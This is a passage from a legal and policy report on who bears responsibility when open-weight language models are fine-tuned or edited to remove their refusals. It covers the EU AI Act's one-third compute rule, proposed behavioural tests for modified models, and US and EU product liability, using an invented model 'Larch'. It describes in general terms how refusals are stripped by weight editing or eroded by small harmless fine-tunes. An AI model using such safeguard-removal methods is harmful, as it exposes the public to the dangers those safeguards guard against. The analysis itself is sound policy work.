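Using a published repair is optional, and people who looked for an uncensored model have already chosen to go without safeguards. They can keep using the old version, which remains available. If the repair is a separate adapter, they can leave it off, and anyone running a model privately can also leave off a guard.

Retraining changes the weights themselves, but someone else can undo the change. Zhang and colleagues alternated harmful training and repair on the same Llama model for five rounds. Both kinds of training became somewhat less effective over time, and the model's general ability declined modestly. Each repair therefore made the next removal of safeguards slightly harder but did not prevent it.

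Users can remove or avoid a repair unless someone else controls the model they use. If the homework app runs on the deployer's server, the pupil cannot switch off its guard or replace the model with an older copy. The deployer can do both, so the pupil stays protected only if the deployer wants to keep the safeguards.

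## The EU AI Act's one-third rule for people who modify models

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on companies that release general-purpose AI models, but almost no one who publishes a fine-tune takes them on. Under European Commission guidelines, a modifier normally becomes responsible only after using more than a third of the computation that went into the original model. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that. Even a modifier who exceeded the threshold would usually have to document the change, but not keep the refusals working.

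### Who counts as a provider

The Act places its duties on the "provider", the person or organisation that develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name, whether or not it charges for the model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) normally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Larch, the invented 8-billion-parameter model, counts as general-purpose, but a model that can only transcribe speech does not, even if its training exceeded that figure.

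Uploading a model to a hub for the first time puts it on the market, even if the developer is outside the EU. The uploader, not the hub, is then the provider. Hugging Face would therefore not take on Alder's duties by storing Larch, although it has separate duties as a host. The rules apply only to models supplied in the course of a commercial activity, so someone who shares a fine-tune purely as a hobby may fall outside them, however large the change.

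A provider's obligations depend on the model's licence and capabilities, according to the European Commission's FAQ.

| Duty | Ordinary model | Ordinary open-source model | Model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
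| EU representative, if the provider is based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Risk assessment, safety testing, mitigation, incident reports and cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

Systemic risk means large-scale danger, for example to public health or security, from the most advanced models. The Act presumes that models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations pose this risk, and the Commission can add other models. Larch is well below that threshold. The duties for ordinary models don't require a model to refuse anything, but the documentation must cover the model's testing and limitations. Downloaders may never see the technical part of the documentation, because even the authorities receive it only on request under the *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act.

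The open-source exemption covers only some open-weight models. The licence must let anyone use, change and redistribute the model without paying, and the developer must publish the weights and basic information about the model. The Commission says a model doesn't qualify if, for example, companies with many users need an extra licence, as they do for Llama 4. A ban on removing safeguards might also disqualify a model, because the Commission accepts proportionate safety limits on how people use a model but expects them to be free to alter it without restriction. A developer that wants the exemption therefore has a small reason to prefer Apache 2.0 to a licence with such a ban.

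### The one-third rule and what it means for Larch

Under the Act, fine-tuning can turn a model into a new one, but the Act does not specify when that happens or who is then responsible, as Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out. In July 2025, the Commission clarified that it regards a modifier as the provider of the changed model only if the modification significantly changes the model's "generality, capabilities, or systemic risk". It treats a modification that used more than a third of the original model's training computation as an indicator of such a change.

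For most language models, the Commission uses the standard estimate of six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of text, in the training data. Larch has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which took about 7.2 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, so the one-third threshold is about 2.4 × 10<sup>23</sup>. If Mira's furniture-shop conversations come to 10 million tokens, training on them once takes about 4.8 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations, or one five-hundred-thousandth of the threshold. She would have to train Larch on more than five trillion tokens to cross it.

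Fine-tuning on far less text than that can damage a model's refusals. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* cites studies in which 100 harmless examples were enough. If each example were 1,000 tokens long, together they would come to a hundredth of the text in Mira's fine-tune. Tools that remove refusals by editing the weights directly need hardly any training computation. Compressing a model normally involves no training, so a redistributor who only compresses a model would not cross the threshold either.

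The rule applies the same way to people who restore safeguards. Microsoft retrained DeepSeek-R1 on about 460,000 examples to make MAI-DS-R1. Even if each example had 10,000 tokens, the total would be 4.6 billion, compared with the 14.8 trillion DeepSeek used to train the underlying model. Microsoft probably used no more than a thousandth of the compute needed to reach the one-third threshold.

The one-third rule is harder to apply to merges because the guidelines don't settle which computation counts. When the Commission estimates whether a merged model has passed the systemic-risk threshold, it counts the computation used to produce all the weights that went into it. If it counted the same way under the one-third rule, someone who merged Larch with a similar model would exceed one third after a few minutes' work.

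If a modifier cannot find out or estimate how much computation the original model took to train, the Commission uses a third of the relevant legal threshold, about 3.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations for an ordinary model and 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> for one with systemic risk. The first figure is about a seventh of Larch's normal threshold, so by keeping its training figures secret, Alder could make the Act apply to smaller modifications of Larch. Mira would still be using 70,000 times less computation than that figure. The second figure is more than four times the computation Alder used to train Larch from scratch.

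### Why the Commission set the threshold so high

In its answers to common questions, the Commission says it set the threshold high enough that most fine-tuning will not bring a developer under the rules, so that the "vast majority" can build on existing models without excessive regulation. It made the threshold relative because the same training data takes more computation on a larger model, so a fixed figure would have treated people who modify large models more harshly. It concedes that few modifications may meet the threshold now, but expects more to do so as modifiers use more computing power.

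The one-third rule is sensible for the duties on ordinary models, because requiring a copyright policy from everyone who publishes a fine-tune would not restore any refusals.

A lower threshold would not have helped much either. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Office Clarifies Key Obligations for AI Models* describes what seems to be the draft from spring 2025, which set a fixed threshold of roughly 3 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations for modifying a general-purpose model. Mira's fine-tune would have fallen below that too, by a factor of more than 6,000. Any threshold low enough to cover the removal of refusals would also cover almost every hobbyist who teaches a model to write in a new style.

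Modifiers who exceed the one-third threshold have fewer duties than the original developer. If the original is an ordinary model, they have to document only their own changes, and their copyright policy and training summary cover only the data they added. If they release the result as open source, the documentation duty no longer applies. If Mira trained Larch on five trillion tokens of furniture-shop conversations and the training removed all its refusals, she would owe the public only a copyright policy and a summary of the conversations.

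If the original model has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified version does too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and meet the safety duties. This is the only part of the rule that could make a modifier responsible for safeguards, and it applies only to people with very large computing budgets.

### Whether a cheap change could still count

The underlying test is whether the change to the model is significant, and the one-third figure is an indicator of that. The Commission says it will always have to assess individual cases. Its guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. A regulator could therefore argue that removing a model's refusals changes its systemic risk significantly, however little computation it took.

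That argument is weak for Larch. Removing its refusals doesn't add any knowledge of chemistry or enable new kinds of tasks. The Act also ties systemic risk to the most advanced models, and Larch is not one of them.

The argument is stronger for a model far above 10<sup>25</sup> operations, because a version that helps anyone who asks about biological weapons is plausibly more dangerous than one that declines. But the Commission's treatment of safeguards elsewhere in the guidelines makes this harder to argue. A developer cannot avoid the systemic-risk category by pointing to its safeguards, because the Commission considers that the risk remains and still needs managing. A modifier could reply that removing safeguards therefore does not create the risk. The Commission could answer that the category depends on what a model can do, while the test for modifiers should also consider how readily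 the model does it, although it has not drawn that distinction.

The European Commission's answers to common questions leave less room for interpretation than its guidelines. Under those answers, a modifier becomes a provider only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" the change uses more than a third of the original computation. *General-purpose AI models*, by lawyers at CMS, considers both computation and whether the change materially alters the model. Its example of modest fine-tuning meets neither test, which leaves open how to treat a change that uses little computation but does materially alter the model.

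The Commission might one day want the broader reading because its powers to demand safety measures or order a model off the market apply to providers. To use those powers against a dangerous derivative, it would have to treat the modifier as a provider. The modifier would then also have to carry out risk assessments and safety tests, which a hobbyist with a laptop could not realistically do. If the Commission ever tries this, the most likely target is a company selling an uncensored version of a very capable model.

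### Tests based on behaviour

One alternative is to measure how much a model's behaviour has changed. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (2025) sets out how a regulator might do this. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues wrote the study for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, which published it in October 2025, three months after the guidelines. It gives their own views, not the Commission's.

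The method they prefer starts by scoring the original and the modified model in four broad areas of ability. The distance between the two models is the sum of the differences:

d = |o₁ − m₁| + |o₂ − m₂| + |o₃ − m₃| + |o₄ − m₄|

Here o₁ to o₄ are the original model's scores and m₁ to m₄ are the modified model's. If fine-tuning raised one score by two levels and lowered another by one, the distance would be 3. The regulator would treat the modified version as a new model if the distance exceeded some limit. Pacchiardi and colleagues don't propose a limit, which they consider a policy choice.

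This would catch a change that used little compute but made a model much more or less capable. It would miss most uncensored models, because a version that had lost its refusals but kept its knowledge would have a distance close to zero. Pacchiardi and colleagues recognise that a model's tendencies, and therefore its risk, can change while its capabilities stay the same. They suggest adding a profile of tendencies to the scores, but leave the details to later work.

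Their other direct method compares the two models' answers question by question and gives a similarity score between −1 and 1, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They like it less because the result depends heavily on which questions the regulator picks. That could be an advantage for measuring refusals, since a set of dangerous requests would show the change at once. But the method works best on multiple-choice questions. With free-form answers, someone has to decide what counts as a refusal, and Han and Takahashi's AI graders disagreed about that too often for a legal duty to depend on such measurements.

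Pacchiardi and colleagues also considered indirect measures of a change, such as its cost or the amount of data or computation it used. They give two reasons to doubt computation as a guide to lost safeguards. Adding skills to a model is much harder than removing them, so the same amount of computation can have very different effects. And computation doesn't measure some changes at all, including compression. The researchers recommend applying one type of change at different strengths, measuring the effect on behaviour, and setting a limit only if the indirect measure predicts that effect well. Researchers could test the effect on refusals in the same way.

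Mira can calculate her computation in a minute, whereas a behavioural test would require running both versions of Larch on a large set of questions. The Commission chose computation partly because small developers can estimate it easily, and it has promised to keep looking for other criteria. If a behavioural test applied only to derivatives of the most capable models, far fewer people would have to run it, and it would still cover the derivatives where a missing refusal matters most.

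### What the original developer still owes

Mira's fine-tuning doesn't add to Alder's duties, so Alder doesn't have to describe, test or repair Mira's version. The Commission treats a developer's later changes to its own model as part of the same model, which the developer must keep documented, but it handles changes by other people separately.

Developers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce that risk for as long as the model is available, even if they release the weights. Under the Commission's guidelines, responsibility moves to a modifier above the one-third threshold partly because the original developer could not reasonably foresee how such a large change would affect the risk. This suggests that the original developer's own assessment should cover smaller, foreseeable changes. Removing a model's refusals is among the easiest changes to foresee, since Hugging Face already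 hosts thousands of models without them.

On that reading, before a company releases the weights of a very capable model, it should assess the model partly by what it would do if it never refused a request. The company might then leave hazardous material out of the training data or decide not to publish the weights. The duty gives the company a reason to build safeguards that survive modification, but doesn't clearly require it to repair a derivative that someone else has published.

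Developers can show that they have met these duties by following the Code of Practice. Those that don't follow it must explain how their own measures meet the duties, and the Commission warns that they may face more requests for information, including about modifications over the model's lifetime.

### When a deployer takes on duties

The Act uses "deployer" differently. The company that builds the homework app would usually be the provider of an AI system, and a school that used the app would be the deployer.

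The heaviest duties on AI systems apply to "high-risk" uses, which include some in education, employment and law enforcement. Providers' duties include managing risks, keeping logs and arranging human oversight. An app that only answers pupils' questions is probably not high-risk, but one that marks work to decide which class a pupil joins probably is.

A deployer can become the provider of a high-risk system in three situations, listed in the European Commission's *Article 25*, a copy of the law as amended in July 2026:

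- It puts its own name on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
- It substantially modifies such a system, which remains high-risk.
- It gives another system a new purpose that makes it high-risk.

None of these depends on computing power. A school that took the furniture shop's chatbot and set it to grade essays could become a provider without changing any of the model's weights. The chatbot's original supplier would then have to tell the school about the chatbot's known limitations and failures, unless the supplier had clearly specified that nobody should turn it into a high-risk system.

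A company that builds a high-risk system must also have a written agreement with the model's supplier covering the information and technical help the company needs. The exemption for suppliers of free open-source tools does not cover general-purpose models. If the company downloaded a compressed copy of Mira's fine-tune, it might need an agreement with a redistributor it knows only by a username, so it would be easier to get the model from Alder.

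These rules will not apply to uses such as education until 2 December 2027, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026). The main requirement for an ordinary homework app is to make clear to pupils that they are talking to a machine, and there is no requirement to check whether it refuses any requests.

The main exception is the EU's new ban on nudification systems, which also covers sexual images of children and applies regardless of how much compute the modification used. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* notes that the introductory text of the amending law lists refusal training, filters and the removal of material from training data as possible safeguards. A company that built an image service on a derivative without refusals could therefore have to add a safeguard, though a filter might be enough.

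### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

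The Commission's AI Office has so far relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expects to use its formal powers when those are not enough, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*. The Commission has also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic, both original developers, about safety incidents, as *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported in late November. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) reports that draft procedural rules would give the Commission five years to impose a fine, and that six kinds of investigative step would each restart that period, up to a limit of ten years.

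Companies that build on a model can complain to the AI Office if its provider breaks the rules. The maker of the homework app could therefore complain about Alder, but not about Mira, because she is not a provider.

The Commission does not appear to have changed the one-third rule since July 2025. It had planned to publish separate guidelines on responsibility along the supply chain in the second or third quarter of 2026, but they do not seem to have come out by early December. Developers of models released before August 2025, such as DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4, have until August 2027 to comply.

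## Who pays when someone else removed the guard: product liability in the United States and Europe

The AI Act lets regulators fine companies, but it does not compensate people who are hurt. Those people have to rely on liability law, which has long dealt with machines whose owners removed the safety guard. In New York, the maker of such a machine is usually not liable for the design but may be liable for failing to warn. New European Union rules can make the person who changed a product liable as its manufacturer, but they exempt free software supplied outside a business. They apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. No court appears to have applied either approach to an uncensored model.

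### A hole in the safety gate

In October 1971, a moulding machine at a New York plastics factory closed on the hand of Gerald Robinson, a 17-year-old who had worked there for about three weeks. The maker, Reed-Prentice, had fitted the machine with a gate over the moulds and with switches that stopped the machine if the gate was open. But the factory had cut a hole of about 6 by 14 inches in the gate's window so that it could mould beads onto a continuous nylon cord, and Robinson's hand went through the hole.

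Reed-Prentice's representatives had seen the same hole in the customer's earlier machines, and the company had written to complain about it but refused to change the design. A jury assigned 40% of the liability to Reed-Prentice and the rest to the factory's owner. New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, reversed this and dismissed the case in *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice Division of Package Machinery Co* (1980). It held that a maker must design a product that is safe when sold. If someone else then destroys a key safety feature and this causes an injury, the maker is not liable for the design, "however foreseeable that modification may have been". This rule is called the substantial modification defence.

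The court feared that any other rule would make manufacturers liable for every injury involving their products. It accepted that the result could leave a worker with nobody to sue, because workers' compensation generally replaces claims against an employer. Judge Fuchsberg dissented. He compared selling the machine to a buyer who was certain to misuse it with handing a loaded gun to a child. The machine cost $28,000, and either a $200 change or another costing $400 to $500 would have made it safe for stringing beads.

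Later decisions limited the defence. In 1986, the New York Court of Appeals let a claim over a forklift with a removable overhead guard proceed, because a jury might find that the forklift was unsafe as sold. In *Hoover v New Holland N. Am., Inc* (2014), the same court upheld a verdict of about $8.8 million over a post-hole digger whose owner had removed its plastic shield. The shield had repeatedly broken in use, and after about four years the owner took it off for good. He later lent the digger to a friend, whose 16-year-old stepdaughter lost an arm when her jacket caught in the machine. The court upheld the verdict because the jury could find that the shield was badly designed to begin with. The jury had assigned 67% of the fault to the companies that made, distributed and sold the digger, 30% to the owner and 3% to the stepfather. A dissenting judge thought this absurd, since the owner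 could have fitted a new shield for $40 in half an hour.

New York's rule doesn't bind other states. In California, where many AI developers are based, a later modification is a complete defence only if it was so extraordinary that the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it. Developers can hardly claim that the removal of refusals was unforeseeable. An injured person would still have to prove that the original model was defective, but the developer could not end the case merely by blaming the modifier.

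### A meat grinder without a warning

Luis Liriano was also 17, and a week into his job, when he lost his hand in a supermarket's meat grinder in 1993. Hobart had made the grinder and sold it by 1961 with a guard held on by three rivets. The guard stayed on for more than thirty years, until Liriano's employer removed it a few weeks before the accident. The grinder had no label warning against using it without the guard, although Hobart had put such warnings on new machines since 1962 and had learned that other customers were removing guards.

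In *Liriano v. Hobart Corp* (1998), the New York Court of Appeals held that a maker can be liable for failing to warn even when the substantial modification defence defeats a design claim. It found the reasons for limiting a maker's duty weaker or absent for warnings, since a label is much cheaper than a machine that nobody can tamper with. The trial judge had dismissed the claim about the design of Hobart's grinder but let the jury consider the missing warning. The jury assigned 5% of the liability to Hobart and 95% to Liriano's employer, and a second trial put a third of the fault on Liriano himself.

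The federal appeals court for the Second Circuit upheld the verdict in its own *Liriano v. Hobart Corp* the following year. Hobart argued that everyone knows meat grinders are dangerous. The judges replied that a warning can also tell people about a safer way to do the job. They compared it to a road sign for a detour around a steep hill, because drivers can see the hill but may not know about the other road. Liriano might not have known that guards existed and that he could ask for one. The court also held that he did not have to prove that a label would have prevented the accident. Once he had shown that a missing warning tends to cause this kind of injury, Hobart had to produce evidence that his case was an exception.

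Bowbeer and Killoran (1999) called this a "strange new duty" in *Liriano v. Hobart Corp*, an article in the Brooklyn Law Review. One of them was a lawyer at 3M, a large manufacturer, so they were not neutral. But they reasonably questioned whether a warning would have prevented the accident, since Liriano could not read English and another warning label Hobart had put on the grinder had already come off.

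New York courts have since repeated that a maker can be liable for failing to warn even if someone else substantially modified the product, but such claims often fail. In 2024 the Second Circuit ruled against a butcher's apprentice who had lost an arm after co-workers removed a grinder's guard. According to Winston & Strawn's *Second Circuit Upholds Dismissal in Meat Grinder Injury Case* (2024), the judges thought he should have known from common sense that the machine was dangerous, so a warning would have made no difference.

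### Whether refusals are like a guard

Suppose a hobbyist removes Larch's refusals and publishes the modified model, and a stranger uses it to build a bomb that injures a passer-by. If the passer-by sued Alder, Larch's developer, in New York over Larch's design, Alder would have a strong defence because it released Larch with working refusals and someone else deliberately removed them. A developer that released a model with no refusals, as Mistral AI did with its first models, could not use this defence.

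The passer-by could argue, as in *Hoover*, that the guard was defective from the start. Automated tools can remove a small model's refusals in minutes, while Liriano's employer had to break three rivets to remove the guard. But a design claim normally requires a feasible alternative. The most promising one is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, which works better for whole fields of science than for everything a model is meant to refuse. The claim would therefore be stronger if the model had helped with a biological weapon than if it had written a phishing email. It would also be stronger if the developer's refusals barely worked before anyone changed the weights, as Anthropic's tests suggest was true of GLM-5.3.

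Accidental erosion resembles *Hoover* more closely. The digger's shield broke while the owner was using the machine for its purpose, and he had not set out to defeat it. Fine-tuning is likewise one of the main reasons developers publish weights. If fine-tuning on Mira's furniture-shop conversations weakened Larch's refusals, a court might treat them as a guard that failed in normal use. Alder could reply that it sold no finished product, and that anyone who retrains a model should test it again.

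Scale makes little difference to Alder's defence in New York, because the court in *Robinson* had already treated foreseeability as irrelevant, but it matters more for the modifier. Robinson's employer altered a few machines on its own premises, whereas a modifier who publishes an uncensored model supplies it to everyone who downloads it, and other accounts may compress and republish it. *Robinson* does not protect whoever altered the product. The employer's protection came from workers' compensation, which would not protect a modifier against a stranger's claim.

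### Warnings, strangers and crimes

A warning would do little about deliberate removal of safeguards. People who download a model labelled "uncensored" know that it lacks refusals, much as the butcher's apprentice should have known that the grinder was dangerous. Many US states let bystanders sue over defective products, but a bystander never sees the model card, so a warning helps them only if it changes what someone else does.

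Warnings are more useful against erosion. Alder could state on Larch's model card that fine-tuning on harmless data may weaken the refusals, and link to a short test. The Second Circuit had this kind of information about a safer alternative in mind, and providing it would cost almost nothing. If Alder knew about the problem and gave no warning, the pupil injured after using the homework app would have a plausible claim against it. Alder would argue that Mira would have ignored a warning, or that it would never have reached the company that built the app. Even if the pupil won, the jury might assign Alder only a small share of the fault, as the jury in Liriano's case did with Hobart.

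Crime also complicates the comparison, because Robinson and Liriano had accidents at work, whereas much of the harm from uncensored models would involve someone deciding to commit a crime. American courts often treat a deliberate crime as breaking the causal link between an earlier mistake and the injury. They generally make an exception when the earlier conduct was careless precisely because it created the risk of that crime. The exception fits the hobbyist well, because refusals exist to stop people from getting this kind of help, but it fits Alder less well, because Alder supplied the refusals and someone else removed them.

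The passer-by would also have to prove that the model helped cause the bombing. The police may never learn which model the bomber ran on a private computer. If they do, the hobbyist will say that the same instructions were available in a library. Investigators could give the bomber's prompts to the original Larch to see whether it refuses. A refusal would be good evidence that the missing safeguards affected the answer, but not that the bomber would have given up without that answer.

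### Garcia and the question of speech

Product liability law applies only to products, and American courts generally do not count ideas or words as products. The leading case on chatbots concerns Character Technologies, a company that ran its own model. Sewell Setzer III, aged 14, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with characters on the company's app, Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google.

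In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of Garcia's claims go ahead. The judge had to assume at that early stage that her allegations were true, so the ruling did not establish what happened. The judge treated the app as a product where her claims concerned its design, such as the lack of age checks and the human mannerisms of its characters, but not where they concerned the ideas it expressed. The company argued that the US Constitution protected the chatbot's output as speech, which its users had a right to receive. The judge was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech, because the company had not explained why words put together by a language model should count as speech.

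FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case summary by a free-speech group, describes this constitutional analysis as cursory. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no higher court reviewed it. Other judges do not have to follow the ruling, but a plaintiff's lawyer could use it to argue that the absence of refusals is a design choice, like the absence of age checks. The developer would answer that the harm came from what the model wrote, and that requiring refusals would mean suppressing certain words.

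The part about Google is more relevant to open-weight developers. Garcia alleged that Google had supplied the app's underlying model as a component. The Florida court said Google would not have supplied a component if Character Technologies had merely used technology similar to what Google had made public. But Garcia also alleged that Google had contributed its own technology and provided specialised computing, and the judge found that enough for the claim to continue.

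Alder is somewhere between these two descriptions. Larch's weights look more like a component than a published idea, because they end up inside the homework app in altered form. But under the Florida rule, a component maker is liable only if the component was defective or the maker took a substantial part in building it into the product. Alder has never heard of the app, so the pupil would have to show that Larch was defective when Alder released it.

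The judge also found that the defendants owed users a duty of care, partly because they could control the risk. Character Technologies could quickly change its app for everyone, whereas Alder cannot change copies that other people have downloaded. Alder could therefore argue that its duty covers only what it did before release and what it tells people afterwards.

Garcia also accused Google of aiding the wrongdoing, a claim that requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing and substantial help. The judge contrasted Google's tailored services with ordinary ones that are open to everybody. Publishing weights for anyone to download looks like an ordinary service. A redistributor who compresses a model at the request of someone who has described a planned fraud would face a greater risk of liability.

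### California's AB 316 and the federal AI LEAD Act

Under California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The rule covers the original developer of a model, anyone who modified it, and the deployer.

AB 316 does not create a new right to sue, and the injured person still has to prove the rest of the case. Defendants may still dispute causation and foreseeability, or argue that another person was at fault. In the Larch case, the law prevents Alder, Mira and the app's maker from blaming Larch. Alder could still blame Mira, Mira could blame the app's maker for not testing the model, and the app's maker could blame both Alder and Mira.

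Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products throughout the United States, removing much of the uncertainty left by *Garcia*. People could sue developers in federal court over unsafe design, missing warnings and broken promises about a system. A deployer that substantially modified a system, or intentionally misused it, could be liable as though it were the developer. That could cover a company that strips the refusals from a model and sells access to it, but it is less clear whether it would cover someone who only publishes weights.

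The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee and does not appear to have passed either chamber by early December 2026. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, after which the bill's supporters would have to introduce it again.

### Europe's new Product Liability Directive

EU Directive 2024/2853 expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether people download it or use it online. The directive replaces rules from 1985, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. The old rules still govern products placed on the market before the directive applies, which include most of today's open-weight models. An app or derivative that a company first offers in 2027 would fall under the new rules.

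Liability under the directive is strict, so the injured person need not show that anyone was careless. They must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between the two. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right. These powers should help someone who has to explain in court how fine-tuning weakened a model's refusals.

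Under the directive, only individuals can claim, and only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property unless they used it solely for work, and the loss of data that they did not use for work at all. Purely financial loss does not count, so a person who loses their savings to a scam written by an uncensored model would probably get nothing. Someone injured by a bomb could claim for medical costs and lost earnings.

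A court would probably treat a bare file of weights as software, because a computer runs the weights to produce answers. This is not quite certain, since the directive's introductory text excludes information, such as the contents of an e-book or "the mere source code of software". Once a company builds the weights into an app, they are at least a component, because the directive defines components to include intangible items.

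### Free software and the person who changes it

The directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, and uploading such software to an open repository does not count as commercial. Supplying it becomes commercial if the developer charges for it or takes users' personal data in exchange, unless the data is used only to improve the software's security or compatibility. Many open-weight developers are companies that publish models to attract customers, and it is unclear whether that alone makes the release commercial. A model under the Llama licence might not qualify in any case, because the directive's introductory text describes free software as something people can freely use, modify and redistribute.

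If a company builds exempt software into a commercial product, the company, rather than the software's author, is liable for defects in that software. So if Mira gives away her fine-tune as a private individual and it makes the homework app dangerous, the app's maker would have to compensate the pupil. Companies that sell products built on free models therefore have a strong reason to test whether those models still refuse harmful requests, whoever weakened the refusals.

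Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it commercially becomes a manufacturer. Where product safety law sets no threshold of its own, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its initial risk assessment, and also creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk. The AI Act's one-third rule concerns who counts as a model's provider, so it probably doesn't decide whether a modification is substantial here, and even a change that took one afternoon could qualify.

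Removing refusals plainly increases the risk, but a modifier could still argue that the change was not substantial because the developer had foreseen it. The AI Act already gives developers of the most capable models reason to consider such a change before release. A court would probably reject the argument, since the directive's wording on foresight seems meant to protect people who make changes that the manufacturer had planned for. Even if the argument succeeded, it might not help the modifier, because the directive's ordinary definition of a manufacturer includes anyone who develops a product or markets it under their own name, and most modifiers who sell a derivative do both.

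### Updates and the manufacturer's control

A manufacturer normally has a defence if the product probably had no defect when it went on the market. Alder would rely on this, as Reed-Prentice did in New York. But the defence does not apply if the defect comes from something still within the manufacturer's control, including a substantial modification or the lack of a software update needed to keep the product safe.

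Control includes changes by other people that the manufacturer "authorises or consents to". Read literally, this could cover the removal of safeguards from a model released under Apache 2.0 or MIT, because those licences allow anyone to change the model in any way. However, the introductory text explains that a manufacturer does not consent to someone else's component merely by making it technically possible to add one, or by not prohibiting it. A court might apply the same reasoning to a general licence. Meta could say that it did not consent, because it bans the intentional removal of safeguards from Llama 4. Until a court rules on permissive licences, using one carries some risk for a commercial developer in Europe, even though it makes the AI Act's open-source exemption easier to obtain.

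Control also covers the ability to supply updates. The directive does not itself require anyone to provide them, but a manufacturer that could have supplied a necessary safety update and did not may be liable for the resulting harm. This is the closest either legal system comes to holding someone liable for failing to restore a safeguard. This liability applies most clearly to a company that runs a model on its own servers, because the company can add a filter or replace the model for every user at once.

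For downloaded weights, the duty is narrower. Alder can publish a repaired Larch but cannot install it on other people's computers, and a manufacturer is not liable when a product's owner fails to install an update. If Alder learned that Larch's own refusals had a serious flaw and published nothing, it would be exposed to liability. Alder probably would not have to repair Mira's version, which it did not make and may not know about. A business that redistributes a compressed copy could be liable for leaving it unrepaired, but only if the law counts the business as a manufacturer. Compression alone may not be the substantial modification that would make it one.

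The directive also limits two common ways of shifting blame. A manufacturer cannot use contract terms to exclude its liability to an injured person, so an "as is" clause in a licence doesn't affect the pupil's claim. If a defect and a third party's act both contributed to the damage, the manufacturer still owes the full amount, though it may be able to recover some of it from the third party. An American jury might reduce the manufacturer's share because of the third party's crime, but the directive doesn't allow that. The injured person must still prove that the defect was a cause of the damage.

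### When a platform could be liable

A hub would rarely be liable under the directive. An online platform may have to compensate injured people in a seller's place only if it lets consumers make contracts with traders and presents the product so that an average consumer would think the platform, or someone it controls, supplied it. Even then, it can avoid liability by identifying a responsible business in the EU, or its own supplier, within a month of the injured person's request. Someone who downloads a free model from a hobbyist's page on Hugging Face has not bought anything from a trader, and the page shows who uploaded it.

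Hugging Face could be liable as a manufacturer for models its own staff made, if it supplied them commercially. The hosting protections in American and European law would usually apply to other people's uploads.

If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the injured person can claim against its importer or its authorised representative in the EU. A model that a user downloads directly from an American uploader may have neither. The injured person would then have to sue a foreign defendant, who may be known only by a username.

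### Three modifiers

Product liability differs sharply for a hobbyist who gives away an uncensored model, a company that sells access to one, and a firm that accidentally weakened a model's refusals while building an app.

| Modifier | US product liability | US negligence | EU directive | Main difficulty for the injured person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist | Unlikely without a commercial supply | Possible | Exempt | Identifying the hobbyist and collecting any money |
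| Company selling access | Probable, if the court sees a design claim | Strong | Applies | Proving causation, and the company's solvency |
| Firm with accidental erosion | Probable for a commercial app | Strong if it never tested refusals | Applies | Showing that intact refusals would have prevented the harm |

In the United States, strict product liability generally applies only to people who supply products as a business, so the passer-by injured by the bomb would have to sue the hobbyist for negligence. That claim would be helped by the fact that the hobbyist removed a safeguard meant to prevent this kind of harm. But the hobbyist may be anonymous or live abroad, and probably couldn't pay for a serious injury. In Europe, the free-software exemption would rule out a claim under the directive unless the hobbyist charged for the model or took paid requests. The passer-by could still sue under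 national negligence laws. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make such claims easier where AI was involved, but withdrew it in 2025.

The company selling access is the easiest of the three to hold liable. It cannot use the substantial modification defence, because it either removed the guard itself or chose a model without one. If it operates in California, AB 316 prevents it from blaming the model. In Europe it would be the manufacturer of an online service that it can update at any time. It might argue that its model is not defective because customers wanted no refusals and got none, but that would not be decisive in Europe, where the test depends on the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect. In the United States, its better argument would be that a court cannot require it to suppress speech.

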